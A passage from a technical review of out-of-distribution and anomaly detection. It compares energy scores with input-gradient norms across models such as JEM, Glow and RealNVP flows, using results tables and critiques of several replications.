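| NATOPS | gestures for directing aircraft | 0.9022 | 0.8792 |
| FITNESS | daily diet, sleep and exercise | 0.8228 | 0.8097 |
| Caltech-101 | photographs of objects | 0.9159 | 0.9077 |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.9689 | 0.9536 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 0.8784 | 0.8681 |

Energy did better than the gradient norm on every dataset except Thyroid, by between 0.007 and 0.023. If the two tests were equally good and the datasets independent, there would be about a 4% chance of one or the other doing better on at least eight of the nine. The results table has no error bars, so the individual gaps are hard to judge.

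The exception, Thyroid, is also doubtful. On that dataset, energy had both higher precision (0.9558 against 0.9527) and higher recall (0.7642 against 0.7479). F1 rises with both, so in a single run energy should also have had the higher F1, about 0.85 rather than the reported 0.8375. Either the figures are averages over several runs or one of them is wrong.

The small gaps may have a simple explanation. Suppose f gives the same output c for every input in some region, which strong noise encourages. The gradient there is x − c, so

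E(x) = ½‖∇E(x)‖² + k,

where k is the energy at c. Within that region the two tests rank inputs identically. They can disagree when they compare inputs from different regions, because the energy includes k, the height of the valley floor, and the gradient norm doesn't. An outlier in a high valley would then have a small gradient and a high energy, without being near a maximum or a saddle point.

Zhai and colleagues show seven outliers from Caltech-101 for which the tests disagreed. All seven looked similar to the normal class. The gradient test classified them as normal because their squared gradient norms were below the threshold of 0.5125, but the energy test flagged them as outliers because their energies were above the threshold of 0.4882. These examples confirm that the failure occurs with real photographs and a learned energy function, but they do not show whether the cause is a saddle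 point, a flat region or a high valley.

The seven examples also don't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected them. On all of Caltech-101, the two tests had almost the same precision (0.9175 for energy, 0.9184 for the gradient) and recall (0.9042 and 0.9037). This suggests that the gradient test alone caught some outliers, and the energy test alone caught about as many.

### Later attempts to repeat the comparison

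Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues (2022), in *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, rebuilt the method and ran it 20 times on each of five tabular datasets. The gradient norm had a higher average AUROC than energy on all five, but by 0.005 or less on four of them. The largest gap was on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a set of simulated network attacks, where the gradient norm scored 0.727 and energy scored 0.707. On that dataset, however, energy had the higher F1, 0.439 against 0.407.

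In *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* (2018), Zenati, Romain and colleagues ran both tests on images, again treating one class as normal and the rest as anomalies. On CIFAR-10 the gradient norm had an AUROC of 0.607 and energy 0.596, with a spread of about 0.1. On SVHN the figures were 0.529 and 0.524, barely better than chance. These results are hard to reconcile with the original ones from Zhai and colleagues, whose reported precision and recall for energy on CIFAR-10 would correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.8 or more, whichever class counts as positive.

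Alvarez and colleagues found a similar discrepancy on Thyroid, where both tests had an F1 of about 0.24 instead of 0.84. Part of the gap may come from the data, because their version of the dataset had 2.5% anomalies, compared with 10% in the original study, and F1 depends strongly on this share. For example, a detector that catches 80% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs has an F1 of 0.71 when 10% of inputs are anomalies, but 0.43 when 2.5% are. Alvarez and colleagues also suspect that some experiments left some of the anomalies out of testing.

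There is therefore little reason to trust the absolute figures from 2016, and neither replication found the small advantage of energy. The models were also small, and in later work on other models the gradient norm sometimes detects out-of-distribution inputs better than the energy does. The original comparison is still useful because both scores came from the same network, so a difference between them can't come from the architecture or from how well training went.

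Many comparisons of energy with reconstruction error lack this control. *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Niimi, 2026) took the energy from a Boltzmann machine, an older type of energy-based model, and the reconstruction error from a separate autoencoder. On a bank's marketing records, the energy had an AUROC of 0.713 and the reconstruction error 0.731, while averaging the two rankings gave 0.745. The two scores evidently contain different information, but some of that difference may come from using different networks rather than from the choice between an energy and its gradient.

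## The 2019 joint energy-based model and its approximate mass score

The gradient norm did beat the energy by a wide margin on a larger model. Grathwohl and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 image classifier so that its free energy also defined a probability density over images, and called the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. They proposed the gradient norm of the log density as a detection score, called approximate mass. With house numbers as the OOD data, the gradient norm had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the log density.

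### Training a classifier to model its inputs

JEM treats exp(f_y(x))/Z as the joint density of an image x and a label y, which leaves the softmax probabilities p(y|x) unchanged. Ordinary training adjusts only these probabilities, which don't depend on the overall level of the logits. JEM uses that level to model the images, by maximising

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x).

The first term is the negative of the usual cross-entropy loss and can be computed exactly. The second needs samples from the model, which are only approximate. Grathwohl and colleagues chose this split to keep the approximation out of the classification term. When they split the log joint density into log p(x|y) and log p(y) instead, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 30.1%.

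The samples come from Langevin dynamics. For each update of the weights, the algorithm takes starting images from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples, replaces about 5% of them with uniform noise, and applies the following step 20 times:

x ← x − ∇ₓE(x) + 0.01 ξ,

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The update then lowers the energy of the training images and raises the energy of the samples, while also reducing the classification error. The samples go back into the buffer, so a chain of steps can continue over many updates. Without the buffer, training needed at least 80 steps per update, each costing about as much as an ordinary training update.

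These steps don't sample correctly from the model. With this step size, the noise should have a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41), which is too large for pixel values that range from −1 to 1. The researchers used noise about 140 times smaller, as is common in this field, and acknowledge that the result is no longer a valid sampler. For small steps and long chains, the procedure would sample from a density proportional to exp(−20,000 E(x)) rather than exp(−E(x)). The chains also didn't converge, and their images almost always looked like frogs early in a chain and like cars later.

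Grathwohl and colleagues also report that their models regularly diverged during training. Occasionally the buffer supplied a sample with unusually high energy, which produced a training gradient orders of magnitude larger than normal. It helped to lower the learning rate, take more Langevin steps, or restart from a saved checkpoint with a different random seed. Clipping the gradients or ignoring the high-energy samples either didn't help or made the model worse.

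Others also had trouble training JEM. In *Non-Generative Energy Based Models* (Piland, Sweet and colleagues, 2023), only about half of the JEM training runs finished. In *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, Knopov (2026) used 40 steps from the start, but all four runs, two of them with a modified sampler, collapsed between epochs 115 and 132, short of the original 150. *No MCMC for me* (2020) replaces the Langevin sampler and reports better detection than the original JEM on all but one dataset.

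### The argument for approximate mass

Approximate mass is meant to test whether an input belongs to the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* defines this set through the entropy H, the average of −log p(x) over the distribution. For a single input, the condition is

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for some small ε. An input can therefore be atypical because its density is too *high*. One model trained on small greyscale images of clothing gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, yet the researchers never saw it generate one.

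Grathwohl and colleagues argue that a point with high density is probably not typical if the density around it is very low, because there is then little probability mass nearby. The density must change rapidly around such a point, so the gradient norm there should be large compared with that of typical inputs.

The argument fails at the peak of a Gaussian, where the gradient is zero, because it assumes that a point with high density outside the typical set must have low density around it. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the density one unit from the peak is 61% of the maximum. A ball of radius 1 around the peak holds only about 10^−4692 of the probability, but a ball of the same size anywhere else holds even less. Typical inputs account for nearly all the probability because there is far more space at a distance of 55 from the centre than close to it, and the gradient at a single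 point does not measure this difference.

The argument works for narrow spikes of density. In high dimensions, nearly all of a spike's volume is on its sides, where the gradient is large, so an OOD input that falls in one will usually have a large gradient norm. A large norm can therefore reveal an input whose density is misleadingly high, but an input with a small norm isn't necessarily typical. The argument also doesn't establish that real OOD images fall in spikes.

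Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, question whether single images concentrate in the typical set. They know of proofs only for special families of distributions, which don't cover general image data. They also fitted a plain multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10, and its log density had an AUROC of 0.02 on SVHN, so the house-number reversal doesn't require a deep network or any spikes. The Gaussian's gradient norm would probably get the ranking backwards too, because house numbers have less fine detail than photographs.

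### The detection results

All models were trained on CIFAR-10. The main comparison used four OOD datasets: SVHN, "interpolated CIFAR-10" (averages of pairs of CIFAR-10 images), CIFAR-100 (small photographs of 100 other classes) and CelebA (celebrity faces). IGEBM is an earlier energy-based model, also trained with Langevin sampling, and the version used for the density and gradient scores was trained without labels. The Wide-ResNet is an ordinary classifier with nearly the same architecture as JEM. Its score is the highest class probability, and a low value counts as anomalous.

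| Model | Detection score | SVHN | Interpolated CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JEM | gradient norm | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| JEM | log density | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM | maximum class probability | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| IGEBM | gradient norm | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| IGEBM | log density | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Glow, without labels | gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
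| Glow, without labels | log density | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Wide-ResNet | maximum class probability | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

For JEM, the gradient norm beat the log density on all four datasets, by 0.04 to 0.16. This is the best evidence in the paper for approximate mass, since both scores use the same network. For IGEBM, the gradient norm did much better than the likelihood on SVHN, slightly better on CIFAR-100, where both scores were close to chance, and worse on the other two datasets. Grathwohl and colleagues nevertheless write that it greatly outperforms the likelihood for IGEBM too.

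The Wide-ResNet needs no Langevin sampling or input gradient, yet it did better than JEM's gradient norm on SVHN and CIFAR-100 and almost as well on the interpolated images. It was clearly worse only on CelebA. JEM's own class probabilities scored an average of 0.825 over the four datasets, compared with 0.805 for its gradient norm. So even someone who had already trained JEM would have had little reason to prefer the gradient norm on these datasets.

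Another test used a blank image, with every value set to zero, as the only OOD input. The AUROC is then the share of CIFAR-10 test images that look less anomalous than the blank image. For JEM's gradient norm this was 0.75. For IGEBM's it was 0.0, so essentially every test image had a larger gradient norm than the blank image. This is the same kind of failure as the one at the centre of a Gaussian, but in a trained network. IGEBM's log density also did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.30, rating the blank image as less anomalous than about 70% of the test images.

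### Why the Glow results matter

Glow's gradient norm is the best detector in the table when tested on SVHN, but it ranks CelebA faces as more normal than CIFAR-10 images.

Glow is also a fairer test of the argument for approximate mass than JEM, because the argument applies to any density and Glow's density is exact. If large gradients generally marked atypical inputs, the gradient norm should work at least as well on Glow as on JEM, but it fell below chance on three of the four datasets. JEM's better results must therefore depend at least partly on how JEM learns its energy.

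The success on SVHN may be little more than the failure of the log density with the sign reversed. Grathwohl and colleagues note that for models with exact densities, the gradient norm is anti-correlated with the likelihood. A simple model shows how that can happen. Suppose that around some kind of image the density looks like a Gaussian with standard deviation s in all D directions. Up to a constant, typical points there have

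E ≈ D log s + D/2 and ‖∇ₓE‖ ≈ √D/s.

Halving s lowers the energy by 0.69D, or about 2,130 for a CIFAR-sized image, and doubles the gradient norm. If images differ mainly in the local width s, the two scores rank them in opposite orders. That seems plausible for smooth images, because a model can predict their pixels from neighbouring ones to within a narrow range.

If two scores rank inputs in exactly opposite orders, their AUROCs add up to 1. For Glow, the AUROCs of the log density and the gradient norm add up to 1.00 on SVHN and 1.01 on CIFAR-100, but 0.78 on the interpolated images and 0.86 on CelebA. Local width may explain the results on SVHN and CIFAR-100, but not those on the other two datasets, where the gradient norm did worse than a reversed log density would have. The pattern also depends on the model. A Glow trained with class labels had gradient-norm AUROCs of 0.47 on SVHN and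 0.01 on the interpolated images.

The log density and the gradient norm also have opposite strengths on corrupted images. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* tested Glow on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and contrast changes. The log density detected noise well but was high for blurred images, while the gradient norm detected blur much better but failed on noise. Averaged over all the corruptions, the AUROC was 0.58 for the log density and 0.42 for the gradient norm. A two-sided combination of the scores reached 0.69. The combination helps because blurred images have both an unusually high density and an unusually large gradient norm.

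### A different explanation for JEM's results

JEM's training may directly produce small gradients at normal images. Each sample in the buffer has just taken 20 almost noiseless steps down the energy gradient, so it should lie where the energy is fairly flat. Training pushes the samples towards the distribution of the training images. If it succeeds, the training images should also lie where the energy is fairly flat, much closer to the minima than samples from the density exp(−E)/Z would. Training does not directly reduce the gradients at other kinds of images in this way.

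Piland and colleagues made a version of this argument and found that gradient norms on the CIFAR-10 training images were smaller under JEM than under a network trained only to classify. They then trained a classifier without Langevin sampling, using a penalty on the gradient norm at the training images instead. Its gradient norm had AUROCs of 0.71 on SVHN, 0.81 on interpolated CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.70, 0.83 and 0.74 for their own JEM models. Each classifier took 15 hours to train, compared with 85 for each JEM model.

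This fits the idea that JEM's gradient norm works because training flattens the energy around normal images, but doesn't prove it, since two networks can reach similar AUROCs for different reasons. The penalty also can't fully explain the detector's success, because a network could satisfy it by making the energy flat everywhere, and then the test would detect nothing. Still, the detector evidently doesn't need a model that has learned to generate images, or a good estimate of their density.

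### How well the figures hold up

The same experiments are the closest replication of the original results. Piland and colleagues used a modified version of the original code and trained five JEM models. The means and standard errors were:

| Detection score | SVHN | Interpolated CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm, 2019 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Gradient norm, 2023 | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.04 |
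| Log density, 2019 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Log density, 2023 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.65 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.01 |

The log density gave the same averages as in 2019. The gradient norm kept a large advantage on the interpolated images and a smaller one on CIFAR-100, but on SVHN its lead shrank from 0.16 to 0.03, well within the error. A standard error of 0.07 over five models implies a standard deviation of about 0.16 between models, so a single run could plausibly give the original 0.83 or a result close to chance.

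Knopov's replication measured the energy but not its gradient norm. It matched the original classification accuracy almost exactly, at 92.88%, but the energy's AUROC on SVHN was only 0.57 and 0.61 in the two runs with the original sampler. Both runs began with an AUROC below 0.5, meaning the energy ranked inputs in the wrong order. In one run, the AUROC reached 0.56 at epoch 65, fell to 0.42 at epoch 85, rose to 0.57 by epoch 105 and fell to 0.50 by epoch 115. Classification accuracy barely changed over that period, so it could not be used to tell when the detector was working.

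Knopov also applied 20 Langevin steps to each test image before measuring its energy, a test that does bear on the gradient. In the better-behaved checkpoint of one run, this lowered the AUROC on all five OOD datasets, for example from 0.78 to 0.59 on a set of scenes. The energy of the OOD images must have fallen more than that of the CIFAR-10 images. For a very small step, the drop in energy is proportional to the squared gradient norm, so this suggests that the OOD images had larger gradient norms. The steps were large, though, and measuring the norm directly would have been better.

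Most later work on JEM doesn't help settle the question because it uses other scores. *JEM++* (2021) and *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) evaluated only the density and the class probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested the gradient norm in 2026, but on an energy function trained by another method. The range of data is also narrow. According to *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024), joint energy-based models perform well mainly on small image datasets, and *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers have tested them almost exclusively on images.

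### Does energy-based training itself help?

JEM's log density scored 0.67 on SVHN and Glow's scored 0.05, which could suggest that energy-based models are better at detection in general. Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) tested this on two image datasets and two tabular ones in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*. They trained energy functions in three ways: Langevin sampling, a form of score matching, and the trained sampler from *No MCMC for me*. They always used the density as the detection score, so their results concern the energy rather than its gradient.

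They measured average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall. With equal numbers of normal and OOD inputs, random scores give about 50% and a completely reversed ranking gives about 31%. Compared with normalizing flows, Langevin training improved average precision by 11.9% on average and the trained sampler improved it by 4.3%, while score matching made it 4.3% worse. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, average precision was 61% with Langevin training and 32% with Glow, but the Langevin result had a spread of 25 points between runs. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021), a master's thesis from the same project, also concludes that plain energy-based models don't inherently outperform other density estimators on most datasets.

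Class labels seemed a more likely source of JEM's advantage, since IGEBM's density and gradient scores came from a model trained without them. Adding a classification loss improved detection of real OOD data by about 30% on average across datasets and training methods, but it made detection 11% worse for CIFAR-10 with Langevin training, the combination closest to JEM. The loss also tended to hurt detection of artificial inputs such as noise and constant images, because the density grew exponentially far from the training data when the loss was heavily weighted.

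Training the energy function on a classifier's internal features instead of pixels gave a more reliable gain. Elflein and colleagues found that this change improved detection of real OOD images by 54% on average, with gains for all three training methods on both image datasets.

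## The 2023 normalizing flow whose gradient ranking reversed during training

The gradient-norm results for JEM and Glow came from fully trained models. In 2023, Chali, Kucher and colleagues tracked the gradient norm while training a normalizing flow (*Improving Normalizing Flows with the Approximate Mass for Out-of-Distribution Detection*). Partway through training, the norm's ranking of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images reversed. They then changed the training objective to prevent this.

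### How a flow assigns a density to an image

If T is a flow's map from images to Gaussian noise, the density of an image x follows from

log p(x) = log p_Z(T(x)) + log |det ∂T/∂x|,

where p_Z is the density of the noise and the determinant measures how much T stretches volume around x.

Chali and colleagues used RealNVP, a flow that builds T from coupling layers. Each layer leaves some pixels unchanged and feeds them to a neural network, which outputs a shift t and a log-scale s for every other pixel. The layer then replaces each of those pixels by

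y = (x + t) · exp(s).

In effect, the layer predicts that the pixel will be near −t with a standard deviation of exp(−s), and y is the prediction error in standard deviations. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that these predictions rely largely on neighbouring pixels having similar colours, which is as true of house numbers as of animals. The likelihood of their RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of only 0.06 on SVHN. Chali and colleagues followed their architecture and settings.

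In a single-layer flow, a predicted pixel contributes −y²/2 + s to the log density, and the derivative with respect to that pixel is −y·exp(s). So the gradient is large where the flow makes a precise prediction (large s) or a poor one (large y). This is only a rough guide, because in a real flow each pixel also affects the predictions for other pixels.

### The reversal between epochs 60 and 100

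Chali and colleagues trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10 and measured the gradient norm on CIFAR-10 and SVHN images after every epoch (one pass through the training data). At epoch 60, the norm was larger on SVHN, as expected from the argument for approximate mass. By epoch 100, it was larger on CIFAR-10. In the main experiments, which ran for 200 epochs, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.0008.

This is near-perfect separation in the wrong direction, and a detector that flagged *small* gradients would have an AUROC of 0.9992. But choosing that direction requires OOD data. The flipped detector would have failed on the same flow at epoch 60, and on a flow that Chali and colleagues trained on FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). That flow's gradient norm had an AUROC of 0.977 on MNIST digits, which flipping the sign would have reduced to 0.023. For Glow, the right direction differed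 between OOD datasets even with a single model.

A two-sided test flags gradient norms that are either unusually high or unusually low, so it would probably have caught most SVHN images at the end of training. It could still have failed earlier. The AUROC must have crossed 0.5 at some point between epochs 60 and 100, and the two sets of gradient norms may have overlapped heavily then. Chali and colleagues don't report a two-sided test.

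### Was the flow overfitting?

Chali and colleagues explain the reversal by writing the gradient norm as

‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖ = ‖∇ₓp(x)‖ / p(x).

Training raises p at the training images, which by itself would make the gradient norm, ‖∇p‖/p, smaller. The paper suggests that the numerator grew even faster, because the density at the training images rose too far above that at neighbouring points. It calls this silent overfitting, since it might not be visible in the likelihood.

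The identity holds for any density, so it can't distinguish overfitting from ordinary learning. Suppose a flow predicts pixels to within 0.1 early in training and to within 0.05 later, and 0.05 is correct for the data. The gradient norm at typical images doubles, although the model has only become more accurate. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the determinant term rewards a flow for becoming more sensitive to its input.

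Chali and colleagues compare CIFAR-10 with SVHN, although the natural test for overfitting is to compare training images with held-out images from the same dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues found very similar likelihoods on training and test images, and concluded that flows do not seem to overfit. In Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model, the log-likelihoods of training and test images differed by about 240 bits per image, much less than the 3,300 bits between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Neither group compared gradients on training and test images, so the density could still be steeper around the training images.

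Another explanation doesn't require overfitting. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with similar average pixel values and, by their figures, about 18% lower total variance. House-number pixels might therefore fall closer to the flow's predictions than the flow's distribution implies, which would make y and the gradient small. The likelihood would then be misleadingly high and the gradient misleadingly small, which fits AUROCs of 0.06 and 0.0008.

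On FashionMNIST, the likelihood and the gradient norm disagreed, as they did for Glow on SVHN. The likelihood of Kirichenko and colleagues' RealNVP had an AUROC of 0.108 on MNIST, while the gradient norm in the later experiment had one of 0.977. In this case, the precision of the predictions on plain images may have outweighed the small errors. The balance between these two effects could plausibly shift during training, which would reverse the gradient ranking without any overfitting. Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the noise density and the determinant separately for Glow, and the same plots for RealNVP at epochs 60 and 100 would help to test this.

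I'd call overfitting a reasonable hypothesis here, but the published evidence doesn't favour it over ordinary learning.

### Adding the gradient norm to the loss

To keep the gradients at normal images small, Chali and colleagues trained the flow to minimise

−log p(x) + α ‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖,

averaged over each batch, with α = 2. Every update requires one backward pass to compute the input gradient and a second, through the first, to find how the weights affect its norm. This is called double backpropagation. Detection still needs only one backward pass.

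A Gaussian example shows what the penalty does to a density. Suppose the data have standard deviation σ in each of D directions, and the model is a Gaussian whose single width s is learned. Using σ√D/s² for the typical gradient norm, the loss is smallest at

s² = σ² + 2ασ/√D.

With D = 3,072 and α = 2, a σ of 1 gives an s of 1.04, so the penalty has little effect. A σ of 0.01 gives an s of 0.029, nearly three times σ, and the gradient norm at normal inputs falls from about 5,540 to 675. The penalty therefore mainly widens narrow densities. Its effect also depends on the scale of the pixel values, so α = 2 may not suit other data.

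Blurring a Gaussian wouldn't correct a reversed ranking if the OOD data lay closer to the mean in every direction, because their gradients would still be smaller. If the penalty works on a flow, it presumably flattens the density more near training images than elsewhere, as a similar penalty may do in classifiers. Its success wouldn't show that overfitting had caused the reversal, because the penalty reduces gradients at training images whatever made them large.

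Chali and colleagues report that α = 2 gave the best results and that the range of workable values was narrower for smaller models. They don't say whether they chose α = 2 using the OOD datasets on which they evaluate the method. If they did, the results are somewhat optimistic.

### Results on other datasets

The penalty raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.0008 to 0.969, and on MNIST from 0.977 to 0.994. Chali and colleagues write that both unpenalized models had larger gradients on normal images, but an AUROC of 0.977 means the opposite for the FashionMNIST model. They also describe the two models as behaving inconsistently, which fits the 0.977 better. If that figure is right, the evidence for a reversal comes from one pair of datasets, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

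They then compared the penalized flow with several other detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance on a network's features and the energy method of Liu and colleagues. The AUROCs were:

| Training data | OOD data | Penalized flow, gradient norm | Mahalanobis | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.969 | 0.936 | 0.999* |
| CIFAR-10 | iNaturalist, animals | 0.968 | 0.745 | 0.647 |
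| CIFAR-10 | iNaturalist, plants | 0.968 | 0.731 | 0.587 |
| CIFAR-10 | DTD (textures) | 0.978 | 0.857 | 0.734 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 (scenes) | 0.968 | 0.522 | 0.753 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.970 | 0.764 | 0.890 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.994 | 0.995 | 1.000* |
| FashionMNIST | EMNIST (letters and digits) | 0.969 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.981 |

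\* The energy detector used this OOD dataset in training.

Chali and colleagues report an average of 97.6% for the penalized flow, 84.0% for energy and 83.8% for Mahalanobis. Without the two starred results, the energy average is 79.4%. The flow's advantage comes entirely from CIFAR-10, since both baselines did about as well as the flow on FashionMNIST.

The energy baseline looks weak, though. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.928 for the energy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on Places365, compared with 0.753 here. The networks differed, but with a gap that large, it is hard to know how much of its lead the flow would keep against a well-tuned classifier.

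One of the baseline results is also impossible as printed. For energy on iNaturalist animals, the table gives an AUROC of 0.647 and a true negative rate of 0.872 at a true positive rate of 95%. An ROC curve through that point has an area of at least 0.95 × 0.872 = 0.83. The true negative rate may be a misprint for 0.087, which would be close to the 0.077 reported for plants.

The flow's results varied little, from 0.968 to 0.978 across six kinds of image. However, Chali and colleagues deliberately chose OOD datasets whose content was far from the training data. They didn't include CIFAR-100, on which Glow's gradient norm had scored close to chance.

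### Training on one class at a time

Chali and colleagues also ran a harder test, treating one class as normal and the rest as anomalies, as Zhai and colleagues had done in 2016. They compared the penalized flow with published results for GradCon, which uses gradients inside a variational autoencoder instead of at its input. The flow averaged 75.2% on MNIST, below GradCon's 97.3%, but did better on CIFAR-10, with 76.1% against 66.4%.

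The MNIST scores varied widely around their average, depending on the digit. The flow scored 0.977 when trained on sixes and 0.572 when trained on nines. When trained on ones it scored 0.064, so the ranking was reversed again, this time with the penalty. Handwritten ones are mostly black background around a simple stroke, so a flow trained on them can predict most pixels very precisely, which may be why the gradients at normal images stay large. Whatever the cause, small gradients at the training images don't guarantee larger ones elsewhere.

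Chali and colleagues think the results are uneven because the input gradient responds more to low-level features than to meaning. Low-level features differ much less between two digits in the same style of handwriting than between clothing and digits. GradCon also compares the directions of gradients, which the norm discards.

### Do early checkpoints detect better?

Stopping at epoch 60 would have avoided the reversal on SVHN without a penalty. In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) tested early stopping more widely, using Glow and gradients with respect to the weights. For each layer, they took the logarithm of the squared gradient norm and fitted a Gaussian to its values on normal images. An image's detection score was the sum over layers of the negative log density under these Gaussians. Both unusually small and unusually large gradients raise this score,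 so a reversal like the one in RealNVP wouldn't necessarily hurt the detector.

Some of their AUROCs for single images were:

| Training data | OOD data | Early checkpoint | Epoch 250 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.865 (epoch 100) | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.541 (epoch 100) | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 0.589 (epoch 100) | 0.700 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.977 (epoch 10) | 0.924 |
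| ImageNet32 | SVHN | 0.895 (epoch 40) | 0.999 |

Montazeran and Köthe conclude that partly trained models mostly match or beat fully trained ones, but many of the differences are tiny, and in the exceptions the fully trained models do much better. They considered ten early epochs and report different ones for different training datasets, from epoch 1 to epoch 150. If they chose these epochs based on detection results, the comparison favours early stopping, because the best of ten checkpoints will often beat the last one by chance.

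Longer training can also help. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025) trained a diffusion model on solutions of the wave equation and used its likelihood to predict when another network would make large errors. The likelihood tracked the errors increasingly well over 500 epochs, and its values stayed consistent over the last 100.

Cook and colleagues saw the opposite with a flow trained on a classifier's internal features, again using likelihood as the score. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC fell from 96.1% at the start of training to 84.4% after about 1,000 epochs. The decline began long before the loss on held-out normal data started to rise, so the usual check for overfitting would not have detected it. The best epoch also depended on the OOD dataset, so there is no obvious way to choose one from normal data alone.

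## Ordinary classifiers, whose training does not fix the energy

Most of the energy functions discussed so far came from models whose training objective depended on the energy or its gradient. Most deployed classifiers train only on cross-entropy, the average of −log p(y|x) over labelled examples. One can still compute a free energy from their logits and take its gradient. But many energies give the same training loss, and the one a network learns probably has larger gradients at familiar inputs than at unfamiliar ones.

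### Adding the same function to every logit

By the chain rule, the free energy E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) has the input gradient −Σ_k p(k|x) ∇ₓf_k(x).

Adding the same function g(x) to all K logits multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), and this factor cancels. The class probabilities, the training loss and the accuracy therefore stay the same. But the energy becomes E(x) − g(x), and its gradient becomes ∇ₓE(x) − ∇ₓg(x).

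Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made this observation about the gradients of individual logits, which researchers often use to show which pixels influenced a decision. It also applies to the free energy. Since g is arbitrary, a classifier with given predictions can have any energy function h(x), because choosing g = E − h makes the energy equal to h. With h = 0, each logit becomes the log of its class probability, and the energy and its gradient are zero everywhere. Someone who saves a classifier's log probabilities and later treats them as logits gets this useless energy.

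So a low training loss doesn't imply a sensible energy. Srinivas and Fleuret also tested this in trained networks. They trained a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-100 and read each logit as the log density of one class. They trained another ResNet with an extra loss term designed to make these densities worse. They then generated images by gradient ascent on a class's logit and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class. The rate fell from 59% for the ordinary network to 16% for the one with the extra term, while classification accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.9%. A penalty on the logit's gradient norm raised the recognition rate to 80%, with an accuracy of 76.6%.

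The ordinary network's densities weren't good either. On average, it gave images with added noise a higher density than the real images.

### What the optimizer and architecture contribute

Real networks don't add arbitrary functions to their logits, because the architecture limits which functions are possible and the optimizer determines which of those is learned. For a typical classifier, we can work out part of what the optimizer does.

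The last layer usually computes f_k(x) = w_k·h(x) + b_k, where h(x) is a vector of features that all classes share. For one training example, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to w_k is (p_k − y_k)h(x), where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The p_k add up to one and so do the y_k, so these gradients add up to zero over the classes. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, therefore never changes the sum of the w_k. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, pulls that sum towards zero. The same holds for the biases if they decay too, so the average logit ends up near zero for every input. (This is only approximate for optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each component of the gradient separately.)

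If the average logit is exactly zero, averaging log p(k|x) = f_k(x) + E(x) over the classes gives

E(x) = (1/K) Σ_k log p(k|x).

The energy is then a function of the class probabilities. It is highest, at −log K, when all classes are equally likely, and it falls as the prediction becomes more confident. It can separate inputs that the top probability can't. Two inputs with top probabilities of 0.99 and 1.0 look similar, but the logs of their small probabilities may differ by several units.

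This also repairs an argument by Liu and colleagues that cross-entropy training lowers the free energy of the training data. The loss for one example is −f_y(x) − E(x), so its second term rewards a high free energy. They reason that the free energy still falls overall because the correct class's logit dominates it. The loss can't guarantee this by itself, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves it unchanged. With the average logit held at zero, however, more confident predictions do mean lower energies.

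The detection results suggest that the energy of an ordinary classifier is far from arbitrary. Liu and colleagues compared the free energy and the highest class probability of a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Here, FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts.

| OOD data | AUROC, class probability | AUROC, energy | FPR95, class probability | FPR95, energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
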